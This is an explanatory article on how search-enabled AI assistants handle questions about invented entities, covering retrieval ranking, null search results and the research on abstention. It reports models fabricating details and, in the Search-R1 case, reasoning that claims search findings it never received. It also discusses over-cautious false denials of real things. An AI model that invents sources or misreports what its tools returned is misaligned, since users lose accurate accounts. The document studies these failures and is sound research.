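# How web search and retrieval affect AI fabrication about things that do not exist

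## What a search can return, and what an assistant can say next

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write fluently about things that do not exist. When a user asks about an invented festival, disease or battle, the model may supply a date, a place and a history. Researchers call fluent but unsupported output hallucination. Fabrication is a type of hallucination in which a model states unsupported details about a named thing. A nonexistent entity is a named person, place, work, event, product or term with no real counterpart, so every detail about one is a fabrication.

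Many assistants are now search-enabled, meaning that the language model can call a search tool and read the results before it answers. Google, which offers such a tool for its Gemini models, lists fewer hallucinations among the benefits, since the model bases its answer on retrieved text, a practice usually called grounding. This helps with a real subject because the search engine finds a page and the model passes on what is there. If the entity doesn't exist, there is no right page to find, and the best the assistant can do is notice the gap and tell the user.

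The "Dock Hill miners' strike" is one of 62,411 invented names and terms in the test set from *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026). The software that generated them split real names into common patterns (here presumably "miners' strike") and rarer, more specific pieces (presumably "Dock Hill"), then combined pieces that had never appeared together. It kept a name only if the exact wording appeared nowhere in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Jung and Gonen then asked language models both neutral questions ("Is this a real event?") and questions that assume the event happened ("When did it take place?"). Models fabricate more often when the question assumes the thing exists. Suppose a user asks a search-enabled assistant when the Dock Hill miners' strike took place.

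### From the question to the answer

According to Google, Gemini reads the question and decides whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results, and writes a reply with citations attached to specific passages. The queries may differ from the user's wording. For Dock Hill, the model might search for "Dock Hill miners' strike date" or add a guessed year.

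In an older arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model has no such choice. The system fetches short passages of text from a collection and gives them to the model along with the question. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version as a fixed sequence that retrieves once and then generates. The model cannot request better passages partway through, and they link this to hallucination when the passages lack the information needed to answer the question. In the newer, "agentic" version, the model uses search as a tool, so it can reword the query, try again or stop.

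Either way, the search tool scores passages against the query, ranks them, and returns the top k, a number the designer chooses. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, gave most of their assistants five passages per search; Microsoft's Azure search service defaults to 50. The model does not see passages ranked below the top k. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) likewise notes that an agent reasons over the returned observations, not over every candidate that the search pipeline processed.

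According to Anthropic, the basic version of its web search tool puts every result into Claude's context window (the text the model can read at one time), and much of that material can be irrelevant to the request. In newer versions, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results before they enter the context window.

### Ranking by shared words

The most common formula for keyword ranking is BM25. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, give the variant that the search library Lucene uses. The score of a passage is a sum over the words t of the query. With the logarithm simplified, it reads:

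$$\text{score}=\sum_{t} w_t\,\frac{f_t}{f_t+k_1L},\qquad w_t=\ln\frac{N+1}{n_t+0.5},\qquad L=1+b\left(\frac{\ell}{m}-1\right)$$

N is the number of passages in the collection, and nₜ is the number that contain the word t. The weight wₜ, known as inverse document frequency, is therefore larger for rare words. In the fraction, fₜ is how often the word occurs in this passage. The fraction rises with repetition but levels off, and k₁ controls how quickly. L adjusts for the passage's length ℓ relative to the average length m, and b sets how heavily the formula penalises long passages. *Off the Beaten Path* (2016) uses k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

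The most important detail for nonexistent entities is that only words found in both the query and the passage add to the sum. A query word missing from the passage does not reduce the sum.

A made-up collection has 1,000 passages, all of average length, so the fraction reduces to f/(f + 1.2). "Miners" occurs in 20 passages and "strike" in 40, while "dock" and "hill" occur in none. With natural logarithms, the weights are 3.89 for "miners", 3.21 for "strike" and 7.60 each for "dock" and "hill". The two words that identify the event have the largest weights, but they add nothing to any passage's score because the formula multiplies their weights by zero in every passage.

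| Passage about | "dock" | "hill" | "miners" | "strike" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the British miners' strike of 1984–85 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4.72 |
| the history of a colliery | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.23 |
| the rules of baseball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| growing tomatoes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top score is 3.89 × 2/3.2 + 3.21 × 3/4.2 = 2.43 + 2.29 = 4.72. At least forty passages score above zero, so a tool that returns five can fill all five places.

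Suppose one passage did describe a Dock Hill miners' strike, using each of the four words once, and no other passage contained "dock" or "hill". That passage would score 9.14, so 4.72 is a poor best score for this query. But the low score is a clue only to someone who knows what a good score would have been, and in the standard set-up of Chandradevan and colleagues the assistant received each passage's rank, title and text, without the score. The index holds plainer evidence. As Yang and colleagues point out, software can check before searching whether a term occurs in the collection and in how many documents. Most retrieval agents send a query and read the snippets without making this check.

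Real collections make the confusion worse, because they often contain the separate words of a name even when they don't contain the name itself. If "dock" occurs in ten of the thousand passages, a passage on a national dock strike that contains "dock" twice, "strike" three times and "miners" once now scores 6.91 and ranks above the passage on the miners' strike.

### Ranking by similarity of meaning

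The other common method compares meanings, or at least tries to. A trained encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, an embedding, and does the same to the query. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) takes the dot product of the two lists as their similarity and fetches the k passages closest to the question. In the notation of *Optimizing Test-Time Query Representations for Dense Retrieval* (2022):

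$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\mathbf{q}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{c},\qquad \mathcal{C}^{q}_{1:k}=\text{top-}k_{\,c\in\mathcal{C}}\;\text{sim}(q,c)$$

The top-k operator sorts the texts c in the collection C by similarity and keeps the first k, without requiring a minimum similarity.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, none with a tidy meaning, but suppose there are just two, one for labour disputes and one for mining. Suppose also that the encoder is barely affected by the unfamiliar place name, so the query becomes (0.7, 0.7). A passage on the 1984–85 miners' strike at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.56 + 0.42 = 0.98. A passage on a dock strike at (0.9, 0.3) scores 0.84, and the tomato passage at (0.1, 0.1) scores 0.14. If the collection held only gardening advice, the tomato passage would rank first.

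Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search* warns developers that a search by embeddings always returns k results if the index holds that many documents, even for nonsensical queries. Full-text search can return nothing when the index lacks the term or phrase. The documentation suggests combining the two methods or setting a minimum score, but the margin for a minimum score can be narrow. In the sample output for a query about which Azure services support full-text search, Azure Search scores 0.800, Azure Application Insights 0.789 and Azure Media Services 0.787. The suggested threshold of 0.8 would keep the right answer by less than a thousandth. Microsoft also advises against thresholds where a system merges keyword and embedding results, because the merged scores are smaller and less stable.

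Commercial engines add further ranking stages to these methods. According to Chandradevan and colleagues, their builders tune each stage to rank results well, not to detect when it has missed. The results of a failed search therefore look the same as those of a successful one.

### What can come back

In early December 2026, a web search for the "Dock Hill" miners' strike returned sixteen results, and none of the excerpts mentioned Dock Hill. The first result was *Chapter 14* (2009), part of an account of 1984, which covers the national dock strike that began that July. The second was *The Nottinghamshire Miners'*, a study whose excerpt contains "Hill" only in the name of a heritage officer, Denis Hill. A web engine uses many signals besides shared words, but this is close to the order we would expect from the toy calculation.

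Four kinds of return are possible when the thing does not exist.

When a search finds nothing, the tool returns a null result, which can be an empty list, a bare code or a sentence of explanation. Chandradevan and colleagues tested how assistants respond to each.

A search may also return a near match, a real entity whose name resembles the one in the question. The same search returned *Hem Heath Colliery and the 1984/85 Miners' Strike* (Diedrich, 2025), which describes how the national strike affected one pit and its community. It covers a miners' strike at a place with a two-word name beginning with H, and it contains many dates that would answer the user's question if the question were about Hem Heath.

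A search may also return pages that are only loosely related. The University of Kent's *History of Mining Strikes*, also among the results, covers the General Strike of 1926 and mentions the miners' stoppage of almost six months. It is clearly not about Dock Hill, but a model could use such details to invent a plausible account of Dock Hill. The line between loosely related pages and near matches is blurry. The dock strike of 1984, for example, shares two words with the query and could go in either group. Both groups are cases of insufficient context, meaning that the retrieved text does not contain what is needed to answer the question.

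Last, the search may return pages that repeat the invention because someone made it up earlier, whether as a joke, by mistake or in machine-written filler. The PhantomBench paper prints the name of the Dock Hill strike in a table, so the strike now has at least one written source. That table labels it as generated, but another page might not.

Jung and Gonen tested their models mostly without search, but noticed that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often do better on invented names when they search the web. They suggest this is likely because the search returns zero matches. The sixteen results make it doubtful that the search literally returns nothing, at least for this name. The assistant more probably receives a page of hits on other subjects and has to work out that the name is missing from all of them.

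### What the assistant can reply

An assistant could give any of the first five replies below after any of the four search outcomes. The last reply is an error about something real, included because an assistant risks making it when it becomes too ready to deny that things exist.

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | "The strike began in May 1912, after a dispute over pay." |
| Silent substitution | "It began in March 1984 and lasted about a year." |
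| Openly offered alternative | "I can't find a Dock Hill strike. Did you mean the one at Hem Heath?" |
| Bare abstention | "I don't know when it took place." |
| Report of absence | "I searched and found no trace of a strike with that name." |
| False denial | "The miners' strike at Hem Heath never happened." |

Silent substitution means answering about a near match without telling the user that the subject has changed. The answer may be entirely accurate about the near match, but to the user it looks just like a fabrication. Researchers often cannot tell the two apart either, because a model that replies "March 1984" may have taken the date from the national strike or guessed it. For this reason, Jung and Gonen exclude silent switches to a different concept from their scoring.

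Abstention means declining to give the requested detail, whatever the stated reason, and some abstentions are much more useful than others. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions they collected into five types. In the first four, the model expresses uncertainty, offers an alternative on the assumption of a typing error, asks for context, or breaks the name into parts and guesses at a meaning. In the fifth, which they label "presume", the model declines to supply the detail but accepts that the thing is real, as in "no exact date survives for the Dock Hill strike". A scorer who counts abstentions gives credit for that reply, even though it leaves the user believing the strike was real.

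A report of absence is an abstention that tells the user the search found no trace of the named thing. When the thing does not exist, this is the most useful of the six replies, whether given alone or with an openly offered alternative. The alternative needs checking, though. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions about invented names and found specific factual claims about related subjects in 23 of them. In 11 of those 23, at least one such claim was false or concerned something else that does not exist. One model correctly doubted a "Delta Air train crash" but then described a 2017 collision at Los Angeles airport that the paper marks as hallucinated. These models were answering from what they had learned in training, without retrieved text, so the results do not show whether search would have prevented such errors.

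Caution that reduces fabrication can also cause false denials, in which an assistant says that something real does not exist. The three small models in Jung and Gonen's comparison that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on common, real ones. Declining to answer about a real entity is milder than denying that it exists, but it comes from the same caution, and a test made up only of nonexistent entities cannot detect it.

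### Three situations that produce the same results

So far we have assumed that the strike never happened, but an assistant doesn't know this. It has only some passages that don't contain an answer, and at least three different situations could explain that.

The thing searched for may not exist, as with the Dock Hill strike. It may exist but be missing from the index. If every page on Hem Heath were deleted from a collection, a search for Hem Heath would return other collieries in the same way. Chandradevan and colleagues call a question an "index hole" when no passage in the index could answer it. Or the thing may be in the index while the requested detail is unknown. Diedrich's article establishes that Hem Heath went through the strike, but there may be no surviving record of the name of the first man to walk out on a given morning.

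The best reply depends on the case. "I found no trace of it" suits Dock Hill. For the index hole, that reply describes the search accurately but misleads a user who takes it as a claim about history. For the unknown detail, it is wrong because the search found the colliery. The fitting reply there is that the event is real but the detail is not on record, which would be misleading if said about Dock Hill.

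Studies often merge index holes with nonexistent entities, largely because index holes are easy to make. A researcher takes questions with known answers and removes the evidence from the index. Chandradevan and colleagues did this with 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, deleting the articles that held each answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did something similar with hard browsing questions, leaving only irrelevant and misleading documents. Because the subjects in both studies are real, results from such experiments apply to nonexistent entities only by analogy. Chandradevan and colleagues also caution that false premises in ordinary use may look different to the assistant.

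The analogy fails most clearly over memory. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the model GLM 5.0 found the right answer within four attempts on 21.3% of questions without any search, but on only 7.4% with the emptied index. The paper treats this drop as a failing, since a robust agent should keep a plausible answer when search turns up no support for it. Chandradevan and colleagues, in a similar experiment, count abstention as the desired outcome. Both positions are defensible for real subjects, where memory is sometimes right. But the Dock Hill strike never happened, so a plausible answer from memory can only be a fabrication. An assistant that learns to trust its memory over a failed search will do well on *LiveBrowseComp* and badly on questions about invented subjects.

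Can the assistant tell which situation it is in? Only by degrees. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that looks for a product specification in a firm's old orders. Let p be the probability that the item is in the records, and α the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is there after k failed searches is

$$\frac{p(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

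With p = 0.5 and α = 0.6, one failed search lowers the probability from 50% to 29%, and three lower it to 6%, but no number of failures lowers it to zero. The model probably overstates the effect of repeated failures because it treats each search as independent, while three rewordings of one query, sent to one engine, will tend to fail together. The formula also covers only whether something is in the records. Judging whether it exists requires estimating how likely a real thing of that kind would be to leave a record. A national strike leaves thousands of pages, but a one-day walkout at a small pit may leave none.

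PhantomBench depends on the same judgement. In practice, Jung and Gonen count a name as nonexistent if it has no exact match in a very large collection whose contents end in 2023. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash check 2,260 of the names with Google Search, it flagged 104 as existing. Some of those may be real things missing from the collection, and others may be names that Gemini confused with similar real ones.

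## Whether the assistant searches, and what it searches for

A search can expose an invented name only if the assistant runs one. A standard RAG system searches every time, but most chat assistants let the model decide, and in everyday use it usually answers without searching. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of four assistants. ChatGPT and Grok searched in about 6% of exchanges, DeepSeek in 5% and Claude in 3%. These shares have risen over time, and many of the exchanges without a search presumably included no request for facts.

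Assistants differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Whether a question about the Dock Hill miners' strike leads to a search may therefore depend largely on which assistant the user uses.

### Instructions from the developer

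Developers can influence whether a model searches by writing rules into its system prompt, the instructions given to the model before the user's first message. Outsiders had extracted the system prompts of three OpenAI models, so Amani and colleagues could swap the search rules among them. o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts under its own rules and on 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. GPT-5.3-chat went from 140 searches under its own rules to 169 under o4-mini's. The rules matter, but the models' own tendencies matter more, since o4-mini under the stricter rules still searched almost three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat under the looser ones.

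There is little official evidence of what these rules require for unfamiliar names. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions it uses when search is on. The other evidence comes from leaked copies and users' posts, which may be incomplete or altered.

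The software developer Willison (2025) reviewed one such leak in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*. Anthropic had instructed Claude 4 to answer from its own knowledge on stable topics and, when it was unclear whether a search was needed, to answer directly and offer to search. A decades-old strike looks like a stable topic, so an assistant following this rule may fabricate a date before offering to check. In the published part of the same prompt, however, Anthropic asked Claude to check possible false presuppositions in the user's message when uncertain.

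A year later the rules had become much stricter. In the leaked *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, even when it is confident of the answer. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, another unofficial copy, marks this section as new. Claude must also search on present-tense questions that seem settled, such as "does X exist". *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) reviews the part of the prompt that Anthropic published, which adds that Claude should try a tool such as search before asking the user to clear up an ambiguity.

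"Is there any record of a Dock Hill miners' strike?" would fall under the present-tense rule, but neither of the two search rules clearly covers "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?", which is about the past. *gpt 5.4 thinking*, a leaked OpenAI prompt on a mirror site, has the same gap. It requires a search whenever a fact might have changed after August 2025, and the date of an old strike does not change.

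A user of OpenAI's developer forum quoted ChatGPT's web-tool rules in the thread *Receiving an unknown tool "browser"*. The rule that best fits an obscure name is "Niche Information", under which ChatGPT should consult web sources directly when an answer would benefit from details that are not widely known. A question about a strike at a small pit qualifies, provided the model detects that it lacks information about the strike.

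### The model's own judgement

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested how well GPT-5-mini, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognise this with their built-in web search. The paper's current version reports tests from August 2026. All the questions concern real things.

One set contains 288 questions whose answers changed after the models' training data ended, such as who currently runs a certain company. The models could search up to twice, but the prompt did not encourage them to. They searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions, depending on the model, and got none right when they did not search.

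The other set contains 783 questions about older facts that the models might have learned in training. Kale ran these with search off and then with search on, so we can compare the questions a model answered correctly without search with the ones it searched for. GPT-5-mini answered 52% correctly without search. Calculating from Kale's counts, I find that it later searched on about 97% of the questions it had got wrong and about 60% of those it had got right. The same calculation for Claude Haiku 4.5 gives about 95% and 75%. Both models ran many unnecessary searches and skipped very few necessary ones. The prompt asked for a confidence score, which may have made them more likely to search.

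If this pattern carried over to invented names, nearly every question about Dock Hill would trigger a search, but there are reasons to doubt that it would. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others, but their decisions seem to have depended partly on time cues, such as a year or the word "recent". They searched on 98% and 99% of the 117 news questions that contained a time cue, but on only 82% and 77% of the rest. Mistral Small searched on 34% of the news questions with a time cue and 2% of those without one.

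So part of what looks like self-knowledge is a reaction to wording. The comparison is rough, because Pathirage and Srijomkwan sorted the questions afterwards, and the questions without a time cue may differ in other ways. Still, a question about an old-sounding strike has no time cue and resembles the general-knowledge questions that these models almost never looked up.

Mistral Small did not search on 152 news questions, and on 90 of those it answered "not enough information", even though it had a search tool that could have supplied the information. When a question is about something that doesn't exist, this answer is harmless, but it is less useful than saying that a search found no sign of it.

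A model can evidently detect that something is unfamiliar without acting on it. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve open models on 1,440 real Polish entities of varying popularity, with fabricated entities as controls. Simple classifiers could estimate a model's familiarity with a name from its internal activity at the end of the question, before it began to answer. Only one of the models, Gemma-4-12B, tended to refuse questions of its own accord. By adding or subtracting a "familiarity" signal inside that model, Brzezinka could lower its refusal rate on unknown entities from 73% to zero, or raise it on well-known ones from 24% to 100%. The experiment tested refusal rather than search, but the decision to search probably also depends on both an internal signal of familiarity and a tendency to act on it.

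None of these studies measured how often invented names trigger a search. Plausible names are probably among the less likely to do so. A model has been trained on a lot of text about miners' strikes, and "Dock Hill" looks like an ordinary place name, so the model can easily produce a plausible answer without searching. Nothing in the question suggests recent news. The user also refers to the strike as a known event, which Jung and Gonen found makes fabrication more likely.

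### What searching every unfamiliar name would cost

One remedy is to require the assistant to search whenever it encounters an unfamiliar name. The direct cost would be small. Kale reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 built-in searches, or one cent each. GPT-5-mini ran 844 searches on the 783 older questions, which cost $8.44, or about 3.4 cents for each wrong answer that search corrected. These figures exclude the cost of processing the retrieved text, and searching also adds delay.

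Search can also make answers worse. Of the questions GPT-5-mini looked up, it had answered 244 correctly without search, and it got 26 of those wrong with search. Search also corrected 246 wrong answers, so it clearly helped overall. Amani and colleagues also found mixed effects when an automated judge scored answers for factuality out of 5. On the 140 prompts where GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, search raised its score from 2.81 to 3.50. On the 825 prompts where Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to search, its score was slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41).

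The extreme case is Search-R1, an open model trained to use a search tool. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports that Search-R1 searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory.

A rule limited to unfamiliar names would avoid most of this waste, because a search has little downside when the model has no information about the name. The main difficulty is that an unfamiliar name may belong to a colleague, a character in the user's novel or an internal project at work. Searching the web for a colleague's name is at best useless and at worst turns up a stranger with the same name. It also passes the name to an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the search provider receives the rewritten query but not the user's account information. The rule would have to apply only when the user wants facts about the public world, which the model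 would also have to judge.

Applying the rule also requires some measure of unfamiliarity. Developers with access to a model's internals could use classifiers like Brzezinka's. Others might ask the model how confident it is, but its answers become less accurate once search is available. In Kale's tests, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 8 to 14 percentage points with search off and 17 to 27 with search on. Developers who rely on stated confidence would do better to ask for it before offering search.

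For a plain factual question about a named thing, a search seems worth a cent and a short delay. The larger worry is that the assistant may search for the wrong thing.

### How the question's assumption gets into the query

Kale compared the models' built-in search with a simple pipeline that searched Google for each of the 288 recent questions and gave the model a summary of the top two results. The pipeline reached 85% to 91% accuracy, compared with 61% to 71% for built-in search. The two used different search engines, so the comparison doesn't show why the pipeline was more accurate. But two annotators reviewed a sample of the failures and traced roughly 40% to 60% of them, depending on the model and question set, to a badly written query.

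In one example, a model had to name the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. It searched for "OKF CEO" and returned the wrong person because the query omitted the year. Omitting part of an invented name would be worse. If the model shortens "Dock Hill miners' strike" to "miners' strike date", it removes the only part of the question that could have revealed that the strike does not exist.

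Assistants routinely shorten users' prompts when they write search queries. Amani and colleagues found that nearly 80% of user prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. The first queries took most of their terms from the user's latest message and the earlier conversation, so an assumption made anywhere in the conversation can end up in the query with no sign that it is an assumption.

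There is little direct evidence on how this affects questions about nonexistent entities, since the available studies of queries use real subjects, but the ranking formula shows the mechanism. Suppose the user asks how many people died in the Dock Hill miners' strike, and the model searches for "Dock Hill miners' strike casualties". If "casualties" occurs in 15 of the 1,000 passages in the made-up collection, its weight is 4.17. A passage on a colliery explosion that contains "miners" twice and "casualties" twice now scores 2.43 + 2.61 = 5.04, above the passage on the 1984–85 strike, which still scores 4.72. The extra word has brought up a page with a death toll, the kind of detail the user asked for, without testing whether the strike happened.

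Later queries may drift further. Amani and colleagues found that as an assistant keeps searching, it adds dates, locations and names, taking some of them from earlier results. This helps narrow the search when the subject is real. But Dock Hill doesn't exist, so the new terms can only come from pages about other things or from the model's own guesses.

Indirect evidence suggests that such guesses do reach the query. In their index-hole experiment, Chandradevan and colleagues also used a filter to remove any passage outside the deleted articles that contained the answer's wording. The filter removed passages in 27% to 36% of searches by Claude models, compared with 18% to 24% for the Qwen models. Their explanation is that Claude "often searches for the answer it already suspects", and a query that includes the answer is more likely to bring up passages that include it too. They make this remark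 in an appendix and base it on how often the filter removed passages, not on a count of the queries themselves.

Searching for a suspected answer is a sensible way to check it when the subject is real, but when the subject is invented, the search may seem to confirm a baseless guess. For example, a model that guesses 1984 as the date of an invented strike and searches for "Dock Hill miners' strike 1984" will find plenty of pages about a real miners' strike that year.

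Asking the search engine whether the strike happened is not necessarily better. In a keyword search, "did the Dock Hill miners' strike happen" only adds the words "did" and "happen", which match all sorts of pages. Searching for only the distinctive part of the name is more promising. In the made-up collection, no passage contains "dock" or "hill", so a keyword search for "Dock Hill" gives every passage a score of zero, and a tool that returns only matching passages returns nothing. But if ten passages mentioned docks, the same query would return five of them, and a search by embeddings returns five passages in either case.

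## What assistants do when a search reports nothing

Search tools seldom return a null result, so testing how an assistant reacts to one requires a tool built to produce it. Chandradevan and colleagues built one for their index-hole questions, all of which concern real things.

### The experiment

Of the 557 questions, 257 come from Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google, and 300 come from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two Wikipedia articles. The researchers ran every question twice, once with the full index and once with the articles that hold the answer removed (about 30 passages per question). They then scanned all 266,969 passages the tool had returned in the second version and found the correct answer in none of them, so an assistant that still answered correctly must have done so from memory.

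Few of the 2,837 candidate questions from Natural Questions qualified. The researchers kept only those where deleting the source articles removed the answer, and they dropped any whose answer was a year, a bare number, or yes or no. A question about the year of the Dock Hill miners' strike would not have qualified, and years are probably among the easiest details to guess.

The study tested seven assistants without further training: the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Search-R1, a small open model that searches on every question. Each could search up to eight times. Search-R1 kept its own prompt. The others shared instructions that asked for an answer of a few words and offered "unknown" as an option, so abstaining mostly meant answering "unknown". The scores cannot be used to separate answers that report an absence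 from those that only abstain.

To isolate the assistant's reaction, the researchers used an oracle, software that could identify which questions no longer had evidence. For those questions, it replaced the passages from every search with a null result. It left all other searches unchanged.

### Who abstains

With ordinary passages, every assistant gave wrong answers to a large share of the unanswerable questions. Of these wrong answers, 65% contained a phrase copied from an irrelevant passage. For Dock Hill, such an answer would be "March 1984", copied from a passage on the national strike.

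The table shows how often six of the assistants abstained on the unanswerable questions, averaged over the two question sets. The last column shows how often they answered correctly from memory when they received ordinary passages.

| Assistant | Abstained: ordinary passages | Abstained: ordinary passages and an instruction in the system prompt | Abstained: explained null result | Right from memory |
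|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 41% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | not tested | 1% | 4% |

The null result raised the average abstention rate of the first three from 24.4% to 83.7% and cut their wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. The paper also reports that accuracy on answerable questions did not change, but the design guaranteed this because the oracle never altered those searches.

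Changing the system prompt had much less effect on the same three assistants. Adding an instruction to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the results held no supporting evidence raised abstention only to 32.3%. With this instruction, the model still has to judge whether the passages contain evidence, which a null result makes unnecessary.

In some set-ups, small models can tell when passages are insufficient to answer a question. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small open models five irrelevant passages, told them to use only those passages and to abstain if they were insufficient, and required them to fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain". The models answered at most 3% of the time. They could not search and had to state their decision explicitly, so they are only loosely comparable to a search-enabled assistant. Still, the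 result suggests that the wrong answers in the other study do not come simply from an inability to recognise irrelevant passages.

When its searches returned nothing, Search-R1 searched more (4.6 times per Natural Questions item, up from 2.9) but otherwise barely changed its behavior. Its training rewarded only answers that matched the correct one, never "unknown", and according to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) most leading search agents learn from a reward of this kind. In 72% of its wrong answers after null results, its reasoning described a finding it had never received. After four null results in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius", which is true in *Hamlet* but did not come from its searches. A user who read such a sentence about the Dock Hill strike would see an invented detail supported by an invented search result.

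Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 ignored the null result for a different reason: they answered from memory. After an explained null result, they were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions and wrong on about 43%, and most of the remaining runs ended without a usable answer. Sonnet 5.5 nearly doubled its searches on Natural Questions, from 2.2 to 4.3, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3. Opus 5.5 never received a null result on 12% of the Natural Questions items and 18% of the HotpotQA items. Since the oracle returned one for every search on these questions, Opus 5.5 presumably did not search.

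Both models responded more to the system prompt, which raised their average abstention from 1.4% to 17.3%, than to the null result, which raised it to 3.2%. One possible reason is that developers train recent models to be cautious about following instructions inside tool results, since a malicious web page could contain some. The study did not test this explanation. It combined the null result and the system-prompt instruction only on the two Qwen models, so we don't know whether the combination would work better on the models that responded weakly to each one alone.

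Sonnet 4.6, which predates the 5.5 generation, also usually answered after a search reported nothing. The null result raised its abstention rate from 5% to 7% on Natural Questions and from 9% to 21% on HotpotQA.

### The wording of the reply

The researchers tried five versions of the tool's reply. These are the average abstention rates of the three assistants that responded well:

| What the tool returned | Abstention |
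|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24.4% |
| Ordinary passages under a warning that they may be irrelevant | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code meaning "null result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice on what to do next | 92.5% |

The explanation begins "No reliable results were found for this query" and adds that the index may not contain the information. The advice is to try a different query or to answer "unknown" if the search results cannot settle the question.

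Most of the effect comes from taking the passages away. An empty list contains no explanation or advice, yet it raises abstention by 55 points. The warning means nearly the same as the explanation but leaves the passages in place, and it raises abstention by fewer than five points. Chandradevan and colleagues think the assistant anchors on the passages it can see. This fits the finding that 65% of wrong answers copied from a passage.

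A version labelled "V+scores", in which Qwen3-8B apparently received the retrieval scores along with the passages, supports the same reading. The model abstained on 14.0% of the Natural Questions items and 13.3% of the HotpotQA items, compared with 15.2% and 12.3% without the scores. Presumably it had no good score for comparison, as in the miners' strike example.

The advice mattered most for Haiku 4.5, whose abstention rate rose from 57% with the explanation alone to 81% when the advice was added. The Qwen models were already close to the maximum. For Qwen3-8B, the advice mainly reduced the number of searches, from 4.1 per HotpotQA question after an explained null result to 1.7 when the reply also contained the advice. For a real subject, though, a reworded query might have found the right page.

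Neither Sonnet 5.5 nor Opus 5.5 abstained more than 8% of the time with any of the wordings. Other recent models can take a tool's reply very literally. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment with failed calls to tools other than search, in which GPT-6 Astra nearly always gave up when an error message recommended a terminal command it could not run. The Claude 5.5 results are therefore weak evidence of how models from other companies would treat a null result.

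### The tool has to notice its own failure

Outside the laboratory, a search tool has no oracle to identify failed searches, so to return a null result it must predict from the passages and their scores that it has missed. If it overlooks a miss, the assistant gets the usual irrelevant passages. If it reports a miss when the search succeeded, which the paper calls a false refusal, the assistant loses evidence it needed and may deny that a real but obscure subject exists.

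Chandradevan and colleagues tried several detectors. The one that takes the least computation is a statistical model that uses only the list of BM25 scores. Its 14 features include the top score, the spread of the scores, and the gap between the first and later results. The researchers set its threshold so that it wrongly refused at most 5% of answerable questions in a separate sample. A slower detector, a cross-encoder, processes the query and a passage together and rates how well they match. The most thorough detector is a language model that discards passages that could not support an answer and reports a null result if none is left.

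The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with Natural Questions before the slash and HotpotQA after it. "Misses caught" is the share of unanswerable questions for which the tool returned at least one null result.

| Detector | Misses caught | False refusals | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15% / 12% |
| Score-based predictor | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% | 26% / 26% |
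| Cross-encoder, 5% limit | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% | 29% / 32% |
| Cross-encoder, 10% limit | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% | 45% / 45% |
| Language-model judge | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% | 54% / 57% |
| Oracle | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 91% / 97% |

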